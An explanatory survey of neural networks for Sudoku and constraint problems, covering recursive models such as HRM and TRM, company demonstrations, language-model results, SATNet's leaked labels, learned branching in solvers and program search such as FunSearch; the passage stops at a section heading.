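Sudoku has the usual advantages of a solved problem: answers are easy to check and the difficulty is adjustable. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) adds that a program can check every move in a logic puzzle and report any rule the move breaks. Solving a puzzle takes dozens or even hundreds of moves, many of which depend on earlier ones.

Sudoku is a hard test for neural networks because one wrong digit makes the whole solution wrong. A network that predicted each digit with 99% accuracy, with independent errors, would correctly complete only 58% of grids with 55 empty squares.

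### Recurrent relational networks

*Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) trains a graph neural network with a node for each of the 81 squares and a link between any two squares that share a row, column or box. If a square holds a 7, a useful message to its neighbours is that none of them can be 7, as in constraint propagation. Training determines what each square sends and how it updates its state when messages arrive, so this message is not programmed in. After every round of messages, the network gives a probability for each digit in each square. Training penalises wrong digits in every round, which favours methods that settle on an answer and stay there.

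The 216,000 puzzles had between 17 and 34 clues. The network solved 94.1% of new 17-clue puzzles after 32 rounds, the number used in training, and 96.6% after 64, so it benefited from more rounds than it was trained with. A version with one round solved none, and even puzzles with 33 clues took about ten rounds.

Palm and colleagues conceded that classical Sudoku programs were "superior in every respect but one": nobody can train them jointly with a network that reads images, because they provide no gradient. The Register joked in *AI taught to beat Sudoku puzzles* that the result would have been useful in 2005, and noted that existing algorithms could already solve the puzzles within a second. Palm replied that the software might help self-driving cars work out how vehicles, cyclists and stop signs affect one another.

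*Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports that a transformer repeating one layer 32 times reached almost the same accuracy on 17-clue puzzles, 96.7%. On one set of grids given as images, the transformer solved 93.5% and the recurrent relational network solved none. On that test, the transformer therefore showed the one advantage that Palm and colleagues had named, which their own network lacked.

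### A harder set of puzzles

A Sudoku with few clues isn't necessarily hard. No Sudoku with fewer than 17 clues has a unique solution, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that when there are only 17, each has to be so informative that the puzzle often has a direct route to the answer. Consistent with this, the fast programs timed in *Nerd Sniped* took about 50 times as long on grids that players had listed as the hardest as on 17-clue grids.

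Wang and colleagues compiled Sudoku-Extreme, which has about 1.15 million easier puzzles and 3.1 million that Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. They reserved a tenth for testing and made sure that no test puzzle was just a training puzzle with its digits relabelled or its rows rearranged. An answer counts only if all 81 squares are right.

The difficulty of a puzzle in the Sudoku-Extreme dataset is the number of times tdoku, a classical solver, has to abandon a guess and backtrack. A puzzle that needs no guesses scores 0, and the average is 22. That is a lot of backtracking for a person, but tdoku does it in microseconds.

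The training data come in two sizes, and results from the two are not comparable. The small version has 1,000 puzzles and is used to test how much a network can learn from little data. The full version has 3,831,994 puzzles.

The networks train on more than the 1,000 original puzzles, though. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) shuffled each puzzle in 1,000 ways that keep it valid, such as exchanging all the 3s and 7s or swapping two rows within the same band of boxes, which gives about a million training grids. The shuffling also gives the network some knowledge of the rules, because whoever writes the shuffling program has to know which changes keep a puzzle valid.

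### Refining an answer in rounds

Wang and colleagues wanted a network that could perform many steps in sequence without needing a separate set of weights for each. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, is a recurrent-depth network with two parts, L and H, each a small transformer. Each part has its own state, which is a list of numbers for every square. L updates its state often and H updates its state rarely. With the settings they used for Sudoku, one round goes like this:

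```
repeat 2 times:
    repeat 2 times:
        low  = L(low + high + puzzle)
    high = H(low + high)
read off a digit for every square from high
```

The next round starts from the current values of "low" and "high", and there are up to 16 rounds. L and H have four layers each and a round uses them six times in total, so a puzzle passes through up to 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers, although the network has weights for only eight.

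During training, the program compares the network's digits with the correct solution after every round, adjusts the weights, and carries the two states into the next round. The network therefore learns to improve unfinished answers, including its own bad ones. Another output estimates whether the current answer is right, so training can move on early to a new puzzle.

Wang and colleagues justified the two speeds by analogy with the brain, and compared their network's activity with recordings from the mouse cortex. Jolicoeur-Martineau thought this made it hard to tell which parts of the design mattered. In her reading, "high" is simply the current answer and "low" is a set of working notes. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has one network with two layers, which updates both:

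```
repeat 3 times:
    repeat 6 times:
        notes  = net(puzzle + answer + notes)
    answer = net(answer + notes)
read off a digit for every square from answer
```

Again there are up to 16 rounds, or 672 layers in all. After training on 1,000 puzzles, HRM solved 55.0% of the test puzzles and TRM solved 87.4%, even though TRM had 5 million weights and HRM had 27 million.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also undid her changes one at a time. The most important was a change to how the error is traced back to adjust the weights. HRM traces it through only the last two of the six steps in a round, on the assumption that the states have almost stopped changing by then, but she found that they had not. TRM traces it through all seven steps of the last pass, and without this change its accuracy fell to 56.5%. Accuracy was 82.4% with separate networks for the notes and the answer, 79.5% with four layers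 and fewer repetitions, and 71.9% with the notes and the answer merged into one state.

### From 55% to 99%

Later networks also relied on repeated refinement. *Random Recursive Models* (Mohamud and Ravanelli, 2026) applied TRM's layers in random order instead of a fixed one, which raised its accuracy slightly. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) needed only a single state. Each number in that state is a running average of the network's outputs. Some of these averages follow the latest output closely and others change slowly, and the program reads the answer only from the slower half. Without the averaging, the same network learned the training puzzles almost perfectly but solved only 55% of new ones.

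Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, changed how TRM is run without changing its weights. They noticed that when TRM fails, its state often circles around one wrong answer for the rest of the run. So they ran it 100 times on each puzzle, adding random noise to the state in every round, and kept the answer that the network scored as most likely to be right. On one puzzle that TRM had failed, 8 of the 100 noisy runs found the solution. Classical local search also uses random restarts to avoid getting stuck on a wrong answer.

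All the networks in this table trained on the same 1,000 puzzles:

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Layers applied per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer, 8 layers | 0% | 8 |
| HRM | 55.0% | 384 |
| TRM | 87.4% | 672 |
| TRM with layers in random order | 89.2% | 672 |
| Single-state TRM, 16 rounds | 91.2% | 672 |
| Single-state TRM, 64 rounds | 96.7% | 2,688 |
| TRM, 100 noisy runs of 64 rounds | 98.75% | 268,800 |
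| Classical solver, no training | 100% | none |

Better network designs raised accuracy from 55% to about 91%, and most of the improvement after that came from extra computation on each puzzle. Sghaier and colleagues found that many separate runs helped TRM more than one longer run did. On a mixture of five kinds of logic puzzle, running TRM 100 times longer raised its accuracy from 81.2% to 83.4%, while 100 separate noisy runs raised it to 94.6%.

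The network's own rating was used to choose among the 100 answers, but this is unnecessary for Sudoku. Any completed grid that keeps the clues and obeys the rules must be the solution, so a few lines of ordinary code could pick out the right answer whenever at least one run found it. That was the case for 99.06% of the puzzles.

Published scores also depend on the training budget and on when training stops. Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice. Both times it reached about 88%, then fell as training continued, to 84.6% in one run and 70.0% in the other. They used some of the test puzzles to choose the best stopping point, which slightly inflates the result. A rival network, FPRM, had a published score of 94.2% from the same 1,000 puzzles, but it ran up to 35,000 times per test puzzle. It reached only 71.1% when Glass and colleagues trained and ran it on their own budget.

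Memorisation largely stops being a problem with the full training set. When Glass and colleagues retrained the Recursive Stem Model on 1,000 puzzles, it learned all of them but solved only about 20% of new ones. The published version, which was trained on 3.8 million puzzles and ran extra rounds at test time, scored 97.5%. Wang and colleagues also describe HRM as nearly perfect with the full set. More data helped their ordinary eight-layer transformer much less, raising its score from 0% to 16.9%.

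Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues (2026) report the highest score from the full set, 99.90%, in *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning*. Their network starts with random numbers in the empty squares and predicts the whole grid. The program then replaces those squares with fresh noise and runs the network again, up to 10,000 times. Only a hidden state carries information from one attempt to the next. When they left out the noise and fed each prediction back in, accuracy fell to about half. They also built part of the rules into the network by letting each square receive information only from squares in its own row, column or box.

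A classical program that takes 157 µs per grid, the slowest of the three averages in *Nerd Sniped* for the hardest list, would solve all 422,786 test puzzles in about 66 seconds. TRM takes up to 36 hours to train on a data-centre chip and fails on about 53,000 of them. With 100 noisy runs it fails on about 5,300, and a network that is right 99.90% of the time would fail on about 420. Sghaier and colleagues estimated, on another set of puzzles, that the noisy runs cost a tenth of a cent per puzzle. At the price they assumed for the chip, that pays for roughly a second and a half of computing, nearly 10,000 times as long as the classical program takes.

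### Two company demonstrations

In February 2026, Logical Intelligence used Sudoku to present Kona, which it calls an energy-based reasoning model. Kona proposes a complete grid, computes an "energy" that is low when the grid obeys the rules, and changes the grid to lower that energy. Hopfield and Tank's 1985 network worked on the same principle. According to the company's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026), Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles in about a week of public use, taking 313 milliseconds on average. The language models in the demonstration, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, solved 2% overall, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%.

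Logical Intelligence had disabled code execution for all the models. It explained that the language models could otherwise have written and run a backtracking solver in Python, which would reveal "nothing about their reasoning ability". It reported that Kona solved nearly 13,000 puzzles in 1.1 hours of computing for $4, while the language models' attempts cost about $11,000. The comparison did not include a classical solver, which at 157 µs per grid would have finished the puzzles Kona solved in about two seconds.

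A month later, Pathway (2026) announced that its model BDH had solved 97.4% of about 250,000 very hard puzzles without writing out any reasoning. The company compared this with scores of 0% for o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7, which it took from Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper instead of testing newer models. It also argued that a language model that writes code to solve Sudoku is escaping the game, not understanding it.

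Both sets of figures come from the companies themselves. Pathway doesn't give BDH's size or the number of puzzles it trained on, so its score doesn't clearly belong in either group of results above. The score was less unusual than the announcement suggests. Two months earlier, in *Speed is Confidence* (2026), Joshua Dillon had reported 96.9% for a version of TRM with 7 million weights, trained by letting four attempts at each puzzle compete.

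### Language models in 2026

Logical Intelligence called the language models' failure "an inherent structural limitation" that more computing power could not remove. It argued that the models write an answer one token at a time and cannot easily revise an early mistake. Results from the spring of 2026 seemed to fit this explanation. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. In May, *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reported that every large reasoning model tested on these puzzles scored 0%.

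By October, Claude Opus 5.5 could solve 27 out of 50 Sudoku puzzles. It wrote an average of about 51,000 tokens per puzzle, and on 14 puzzles it reached the length limit before giving an answer. Some attempts by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol ended in an error after as long as 52 minutes. Most of the wrong answers from the three models broke a rule, for instance by repeating a digit in a row.

A score of 54% is poor next to TRM's, even though TRM is far smaller. But the 54% score refutes the claim that models of this kind are structurally unable to solve such puzzles. That claim never had theoretical support, because a model that uses chain of thought can write that a guess has failed and try another.

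Language models succeeded sooner on easier puzzles. Waugh tested 51 models in early 2026 on a set that included 15 Sudoku grids. GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, solved three of the 15 with a single answer per grid. It solved five when it could also make moves one by one and have a program check the board. *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) reports that feedback from a classical solver after each step also helped GPT-5.5 considerably on grids given as images.

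A language model that can run code doesn't need to be trained on Sudoku. Norvig's complete solver is about a page of Python, and a model that writes and runs such a program is as accurate as the program. Both companies assumed that language models could do this, so they argued for leaving code out.

### The objection and the reply

Critics say that the natural comparison for a Sudoku network is a Sudoku solver, and that comparing it with a language model that cannot run code is a way to avoid losing. The companies reply that they are comparing architectures. Disabling code is reasonable when testing whether a network can search for a solution internally, because otherwise it could pass the search to a program.

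The company demonstrations were not a fair comparison of architectures, because Kona had learned Sudoku and the language models had no special training in it. Logical Intelligence says that training them would have tested their memory of solved puzzles, but using new test puzzles, as Sudoku-Extreme does, can avoid this. Mohamud and Ravanelli trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on another collection of Sudoku puzzles. It writes its answer one token at a time, as a language model does, and it completed 85.8% of the puzzles held back for testing. It had help with the reasoning, because its training examples listed the squares in the order in which a solver had filled them in, but writing in sequence didn't prevent it from solving most of the puzzles.

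The companies also want their results to support practical uses, not only a finding about architecture. Logical Intelligence names chip design and energy grids as uses for Kona, and Pathway names scheduling and supply chains for BDH. People already use classical constraint solvers for many such problems. A customer with one of these problems needs whichever method works best, so the classical solver is the right comparison and code should be allowed.

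Sakana AI (2025) responded to the objection by changing the puzzles. It agreed that computers had long been able to solve Sudoku by trying many numbers quickly, and built a benchmark, Sudoku-Bench, that includes handmade puzzles with unusual rules. One involves finding a rat's path through a maze of teleporters. A solver cannot start on these puzzles until someone has understood the rules and written them down formally, so the benchmark measures that understanding, which the solver doesn't supply. The handmade puzzles are easy for ordinary search, needing an average of only 0.45 backtracks by Wang and colleagues' measure.

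### What a Sudoku score can establish

Sudoku experiments are most informative when two networks train on the same data and differ in one respect. Wang and colleagues' ordinary transformer was the same size as HRM and trained on the same 1,000 puzzles, yet it solved none of the test puzzles. This is good evidence that repeated refinement helps with this kind of problem. Experiments by Jolicoeur-Martineau and by Glass and colleagues are equally useful because they show that the brain-like hierarchy was unnecessary.

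*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) compares the number of steps that two recurrent-depth networks took on 42,023 puzzles with Sudoku-Extreme's measure of difficulty, the number of backtracks tdoku needed. The rank correlations were 0.37 and 0.20, where 1 would mean that the two orders agreed exactly. So the networks tended to run longer on puzzles that needed more backtracking, but the relationship was loose. Wang and colleagues thought that HRM's intermediate grids looked like a backtracking search, though Ren and Liu later found that HRM's behavior was closer to guessing.

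A high score on Sudoku doesn't show that a design is good at reasoning in general. The version of TRM that solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme mixes information between squares using a fixed table of weights, one for each pair of positions. The same design scored 0% on a benchmark of 30×30 mazes. A version that uses a transformer's attention instead solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudoku puzzles. The fixed table also rules out larger grids, because it has no weights for the extra squares. Norvig's method works on 16×16 Sudoku with small changes to the program, although it can take a very long time on hard grids of that size.

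These experiments also don't explain why the networks work. Minton and colleagues analysed the Hubble network and found a rule that can be stated in one sentence, but Jolicoeur-Martineau's work produced a smaller network rather than an explanation. She writes that it is still unexplained why repeating a small network helps so much more than using a larger one. She suspects that small networks are less prone to memorising their training puzzles, but has no theory to support this.

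## Networks working beside a classical solver

One reasonable position is that a network should do only what a classical solver cannot, which is mostly to write the formal statement of the problem. Using a network to guide the search is harder to justify, because it has to outperform a rule the solver already has.

### Reading the clues

Sudoku Assistant is a phone app that photographs a printed puzzle, reads it with a neural network and passes the result to a constraint solver. Berden and Guns explain in *Sudoku Assistant* that the connection between the two parts matters because a network that reads each square with 99% accuracy would read all 81 correctly only 44% of the time.

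The app therefore gives the solver the network's probability for every digit in every square. The solver looks for the valid grid whose digits have the highest product of probabilities. Suppose two squares in one column both look like a 2. For the upper square, the network gives 2 a probability of 0.9 and 7 a probability of 0.05. For the lower one, it gives 2 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.35. They can't both be 2. Changing the lower square to 3 gives 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315, while changing the upper one to 7 gives only 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so the solver changes the lower one unless that conflicts with the rest of the grid.

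### Learning the rules

When nobody has written the rules down, a network can try to infer them from solved instances. This is difficult because training needs a gradient. A small change to a solver's input usually leaves its answer exactly the same, and occasionally makes it jump to a different one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show how to adjust the network.

*SATNet* (2019) gets around this by replacing the solver with a smooth approximation. A SATNet layer contains a list of clauses whose entries are adjustable numbers, and it approximately maximizes the number of clauses satisfied. It represents true-or-false variables as vectors, much as Goemans and Williamson's algorithm does for maximum cut, so a small change in a clause makes a small change in the output. After training on 9,000 solved Sudoku grids, with no rules supplied, it solved about 98% of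 new ones. Those grids were easy, with 36 clues on average. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues tested SATNet on 17-clue grids, and it solved 86%.

Another option is to keep the real solver and call it twice, as Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019) do in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*. Suppose a network predicts from a map that route A costs 5 and route B costs 7. The solver picks A, but in the training example B is cheaper. The method raises A's cost and lowers B's, say by 2 each, and runs the solver again. With costs of 7 and 5, the solver picks B. Training then uses the difference between the two answers to raise the network's prediction for A and lower its prediction for B. A shift of 0.5 would have been too small, because the solver would have picked A again, leaving no difference to learn from.

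Vlastelica and colleagues trained networks this way with unmodified solvers, including Gurobi and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. In one task, the network was given pictures of terrain from the video game Warcraft II, along with the easiest path across each, and had to estimate how hard each tile was to cross.

Training with a solver in the loop can be very slow, particularly at the start, when the network's nearly random predictions produce difficult instances for the solver. Defresne and colleagues cite an earlier method of this kind that learned Sudoku perfectly from 1,000 grids but took over 50 hours to train.

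They moved the solver out of the loop. Their solver, toulbar2, handles problems in which each pair of variables has a table of costs, and it finds the assignment with the lowest total. The network receives the coordinates of two squares and produces a 9 × 9 table with a cost for each combination of digits. For two squares in the same row, the table should have positive costs where the digits are equal and zeros elsewhere. Training takes a solved grid and checks how well the tables predict each square from the other 80:

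```
cost of digit v in square i = sum, over the other squares j, of the
                              table entry for v in i and j's digit in j
probability of v            = e^(−cost of v) / (sum of e^(−cost) over all nine digits)
```

This training method needs only addition and a few exponentials, but its plain form failed completely on Sudoku. Once the network has learned the row rule, it can predict any digit from the other eight in its row, so the error falls to almost nothing and the network never learns the column and box rules. Defresne and colleagues fixed this by ignoring ten randomly chosen squares in each prediction. With part of the row missing, the network has to use the columns and boxes too.

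After this change, 100 solved grids and about three and a half minutes of training were enough for toulbar2 to solve all 1,000 new 17-clue grids using the learned tables, in each of ten training runs. An earlier version, in *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2023), did the same with 200 training grids. The recurrent relational network and the recurrent transformer, which have no solver, trained on 180,000 grids and failed on about 3% of the test grids.

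When Defresne and colleagues converted the costs into strict rules, they got exactly the 810 pairs of squares that must differ in Sudoku. A complete solver with the right rules cannot fail on any grid, so the 100% result applies to every Sudoku, not just those in the test. A test score can't establish this for a network that produces the solution itself.

The comparison with pure networks is somewhat uneven, because toulbar2 supplied the search and the design allowed only rules about pairs of squares, which suits Sudoku. Defresne and colleagues reply that other networks also work with pairs, and that learning rules is a much smaller task than learning to turn puzzles into solutions. Counting the possibilities supports the second point. There are about 10^79,000 ways to fill in yes-or-no tables for all the pairs of squares, while the number of functions from partly filled grids to full ones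 has more than 10^82 digits.

But Defresne and colleagues' comparison includes a program by Bessiere and colleagues that learned the rules from 200 grids in under a minute without a neural network. If the examples are already in symbols, even learning the rules doesn't require a network. A network becomes useful when the rules depend on messier data, such as the shape of a protein.

Designing a protein means choosing one of 20 amino acids for each position in a chain so that the chain folds into a given shape. The forces involved are too complicated for anyone to write down exact costs. Defresne and colleagues trained a network to produce 20 × 20 cost tables from the shape. On small proteins, the resulting designs matched the natural sequence at 33.0% of positions, compared with 17.9% for the energy function in Rosetta, a widely used design program. Schiex's slides, *A neuro-symbolic approach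 to learn How to solve (serious) puzzles from solutions*, give a figure of 48.4% on a larger test set, compared with 45.9% for ProteinMPNN, a purely neural method. Matching the natural sequence is only an indirect measure of success, since very different sequences can fold into the same shape. Schiex's group has also designed molecules that bind to the SARS-CoV-2 virus and had them tested in the laboratory.

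### Visual Sudoku and the leaked labels

In visual Sudoku, the clues are images of handwritten digits, and a system has to learn to read the digits and solve the puzzles at the same time. SATNet solved 63.2% of these puzzles. This result was responsible for much of the excitement about its paper, which won an honourable mention at a leading machine-learning conference.

Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training data included the answers to half the task, reading the digits. The target for each puzzle was the completed grid, including the squares that held clues. This is harmless when the clues are symbols, because SATNet passes them through unchanged. When the clues are images, a picture of a 7 comes with the label "7", and training can use the label to teach the digit reader directly. Once they removed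 these labels, SATNet solved none of the puzzles. Even with the labels, eight of their ten training runs failed completely. They pointed out that anyone who has such labels would do better to train the digit reader separately.

In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021), Topan, Rolnick and Si repaired the method by first sorting the images into nine groups by appearance, which needs no labels. SATNet then simultaneously learned the rules and which digit each group represented. This raised the score from 0% to 64.8%.

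Defresne and colleagues also withheld the labels. During training, they had toulbar2 fill in each clue with whatever digit best fitted the rules learned so far. This puts a solver back in the training loop, but its task is easy because only a few squares are open. The system solved 92% to 93% of grids with 17 to 34 clues. The digit reader's first guesses would have been enough for only about 70%, and the solver raised that share by correcting misread digits, as the phone app does.

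A Sudoku app doesn't need to learn to read digits without labels, because labelled images of digits are plentiful. Visual Sudoku without labels is a test for applications where nobody can identify the symbols. The original SATNet result had seemed to show that learning without labels already worked.

### Translating words into constraints

Zebra puzzles describe a row of houses and give clues such as "the doctor lives somewhere to the left of the cat owner". The task is to work out who lives where and what each person owns. *ZebraLogic* (2025) presented a benchmark of 1,000 of these puzzles and found that language models' accuracy dropped sharply as the puzzles got larger.

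Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral (2025), in *Logic.py*, had a language model translate the puzzles instead of solving them. Logic.py is a small language based on Python. The model first lists the houses and the possible values, then writes each clue as a condition. The clue about the doctor might look like this:

```
a = nondet(houses)            # a is one of the houses
assume(a.job == "doctor")     # it is the doctor's
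b = nondet(houses)
assume(b.pet == "cat")
assert a.number < b.number    # what the clue requires
```

A program turns the puzzle's conditions into a formula, and a constraint solver finds values that satisfy it. The language model has to understand each clue but doesn't have to search for the solution. With the solver, Llama 3.1 70B solved 91.4% of the puzzles, up from 24.9% without it. On the harder puzzles, its score rose from 6% to 89%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which is much better at reasoning, solved 71.4% without a solver.

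Kesseli and colleagues' program detects invalid code or contradictory conditions from the model and starts again. But if a condition is too weak, the puzzle has several solutions, and the program may return the wrong one without warning.

Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, closed part of this gap with a program that also checks for a second solution. A proper zebra puzzle has only one, so a second means that the translation is too loose, and the language model has to revise it. A mistranslation that leaves exactly one solution still goes undetected. Using an open model with 24 billion weights, they solved 97.9% of the same 1,000 puzzles. On a new set of larger puzzles, they solved about 85% at best, while Logic.py with the same group of models solved between 6% and 36.5%.

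The best score for an unaided model on the public leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%. It came from o3-mini, a model from January 2025, so it gives little idea of how the strongest models of 2026 would do on their own. Limits on output length also distort the results. One of Skaisgiris and colleagues' models solved 33.5% of the largest puzzles in the original set with up to 4,096 tokens per call, but the same model and method solved 94% of even larger puzzles with up to 30,720.

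### Guiding the search

Suppose a workshop makes a profit of 50 on each table and 40 on each chair. It has room for five items and 45 hours of labour, and a table takes ten hours and a chair six. Finding the best plan is an integer program: the profit and the limits are simple weighted sums, and the answers must be whole numbers. Solvers use a method called branch and bound:

1. Ignore the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy. The best plan is then 3.75 tables and 1.25 chairs, with a profit of 237.5. No whole-number plan can beat that.
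2. Branch on the tables. Any real plan has either at most three tables or at least four. With at most three, the best is three tables and two chairs, for 230. With at least four, the profit is at most 233.3, with a fraction of a chair.
3. The second group might still contain something better than 230, so branch on the chairs. With no chairs, the profit is at most 225. With one or more chairs and four tables, there isn't enough time. The best plan therefore makes 230.

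This took four subproblems after the first. A solver that branched on the chairs first would need six and would still arrive at 230. A bad choice cannot make the solver miss the best plan, because the two branches together always contain every whole-number plan and the solver calculates the limits itself. Bad choices only add work, although a series of them can add a vast amount on large problems.

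Strong branching is a very good way to choose, and it works by trying every candidate before committing to one. Branching on the tables lowers the limit of 237.5 by 7.5 on one side and 4.2 on the other, and branching on the chairs lowers it by 2.5 and 7.5. Strong branching multiplies the two drops for each candidate, which gives about 31 for tables and 19 for chairs, so it picks the tables. It usually needs few subproblems, but testing every candidate takes so long that solvers use it sparingly.

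In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) trained a graph neural network to predict strong branching's choices, using 100,000 recorded decisions for each type of problem, and put it into the solver SCIP. On set covering, which means choosing the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that includes every item, the network's first choice matched strong branching's in only 65.5% of cases. Even so, SCIP solved medium-sized instances in 42 seconds with the network, compared with 60 seconds with its default rule.

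On medium-sized independent-set problems, the network slowed SCIP from 111 seconds to 193. SCIP finished only 82 of 100 runs within an hour, compared with all 100 under its default rule. Bad guidance can therefore cause a solver to run out of time before it proves its solution optimal.

Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026), in *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, asked whether the job needs a neural network. Their alternative is a formula with about 1,600 terms for set covering, compared with the network's 64,000 weights. It scores each variable from simple measurements, such as how far its current value is from a whole number. These are the results on medium-sized set-covering problems:

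| Branching rule | Time | Subproblems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCIP's default | 60 s | not comparable |
| Graph neural network, ordinary processor | 125 s | 1,932 |
| Graph neural network, with a graphics chip | 48 s | 1,932 |
| Formula, ordinary processor | 40 s | 2,337 |

The network made better choices, but the formula took so much less computation to evaluate that it performed better overall. A smaller formula trained on only nine instances of this size took 41 seconds. Learning from data clearly helped here, but a neural network was a computationally demanding way to do it. On the largest independent-set problems, SCIP's default rule finished slightly more runs than either formula and twice as many as the network.

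All these tests used generated instances of the same types as in training. Users of the best commercial software might also gain less. In FrontierCO, adding a network to SCIP helped, but Gurobi did better with no network.

SAT solvers make branching decisions so quickly that running a network for each one would slow them down too much. Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, run the network once per formula to give every variable a weight and a preferred value. The solver multiplies its own score for each variable by the weight, so its choices can still change as the search proceeds. Training rewards the network when the solver needs fewer decisions. The guided solvers were more than twice as fast in some cases. *NeuroBack* (2021) also runs its network only once, to predict values for the solver to start from. According to *G4SATBench* (2023), earlier work found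 that predictions with about 90% accuracy were enough to improve a modern solver's search.

A learned model can also choose which solver to run. Xu, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown described the best-known example in *SATzilla* (2008). SATzilla measures a formula's features, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, predicts how long each of several solvers would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. It won three gold medals at the 2007 SAT Competition. Its predictions came from a form of linear regression, not a neural network. A wrong choice usually means a longer wait, but if SATzilla picks a local search solver for a formula with no solution, that solver never gives an answer.

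### Use in production

Learned branching had not become standard by April 2026, when Bayramoğlu and colleagues described hybrid branching, a rule designed by people, as the default in the leading solvers. Two commercial solvers do use machine learning for smaller decisions. IBM's CPLEX uses a classifier to decide whether to convert certain quadratic problems into linear ones before solving them (Bonami, Lodi and Zarpellon, 2022). FICO's Xpress uses a trained model to choose between two ways of rescaling the numbers in a problem, and has done so by default since 2020 (Berthold and Hendel, 2021, *Learning to Scale Mixed-Integer Programs*). Neither model is a neural network. Each is used for one decision at the start, so it adds almost nothing to the running time.

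There is little published evidence of neural networks guiding solvers in everyday industrial use. Companies seldom describe how their solvers or planning systems work internally, so some may use neural networks without saying so.

### A comparison with database indexes

Database researchers have had a similar argument about indexes, which find where a record with a given key is stored. For decades the standard index has been the B-tree, which narrows the search step by step. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017), Kraska, Beutel and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the position from the key. The program records the largest error the model makes on the stored keys. If the model predicts position 5,000 and the largest error is 50, the program searches positions 4,950 to 5,050. As with branching, a poor prediction slows the search but doesn't make the result wrong.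 Kraska and colleagues reported speeds up to 70% higher than those of optimised B-trees, with a fraction of the memory.

Other researchers published rebuttals within weeks. Thomas Neumann, a database researcher, showed that a B-tree with simple interpolation between keys was competitive. Bailis and colleagues at Stanford argued that a well-designed classical hash table could outperform the learned version. Critics also objected that the original design couldn't handle new records, which most databases receive constantly.

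The idea of learned indexes has held up better against the rebuttals than the use of neural networks in them. Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes*, found that learned indexes beat well-tuned classical ones on data that fits in memory and doesn't change. But the indexes they tested made predictions with simple functions, such as straight lines and splines fitted to the keys.

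## Networks that write the algorithm

A neural network can also write a solver's code, after which the solver runs without the network. The solver is then an ordinary program, so most objections to learned solvers don't apply. It needs no special chip and can be as fast as any code people write. People can read it, test it on unfamiliar instances and sometimes prove it correct on all of them. The program may still be bad, but researchers can find that out with the tests they already use on classical solvers.

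### Generate, test and select

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaDev. Its network chose machine instructions one at a time and was rewarded for code that sorted correctly and quickly. AlphaDev wrote routines for sorting three to five items, which larger sorting programs call constantly. Its routine for three items used 17 instructions instead of 18. The saving was possible because the old routine computed the smallest of A, B and C when B was already known to be no larger than C, and comparing A with B was enough. A widely used C++ library adopted the new routines. They made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

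Later systems use language models to write the code. In FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, a person supplies a simple starting program and a way to score programs. The system then repeats three steps:

1. Show the language model some of the best programs so far and ask for a better one.
2. Run the new program on a set of instances, and discard it if it crashes or breaks a rule.
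3. Score it by the quality of its solutions, and keep the high scorers for later prompts.

The language model can be wrong most of the time, because the test filters out the algorithms that fail. But the test has to be automatic and fairly quick, as it usually is for constraint problems.

FunSearch usually needs to generate millions of programs. In *Evolution of Heuristics*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) reduced this number by having the model describe each idea in words before coding it, and by using five kinds of request. With two of them, the model comes up with new ideas, either as different as possible from the programs it is shown or built on what those programs have in common. With the other three, it improves a program, changes its numerical settings or removes parts it doesn't need. For one problem, they ran 20 generations, making each kind of request 20 times per generation and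 keeping the 20 best programs, for a total of 2,000 new programs. They used GPT-3.5 and got better results than FunSearch.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same loop to longer programs. One of its heuristics assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with plenty of free memory but no free processor is useless for most jobs, so the heuristic favours machines where a job would take similar shares of both. According to Google DeepMind, the heuristic recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company chose it over a network trained by reinforcement learning to make the same decisions, because the code performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy.

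### From prompt to packing rule

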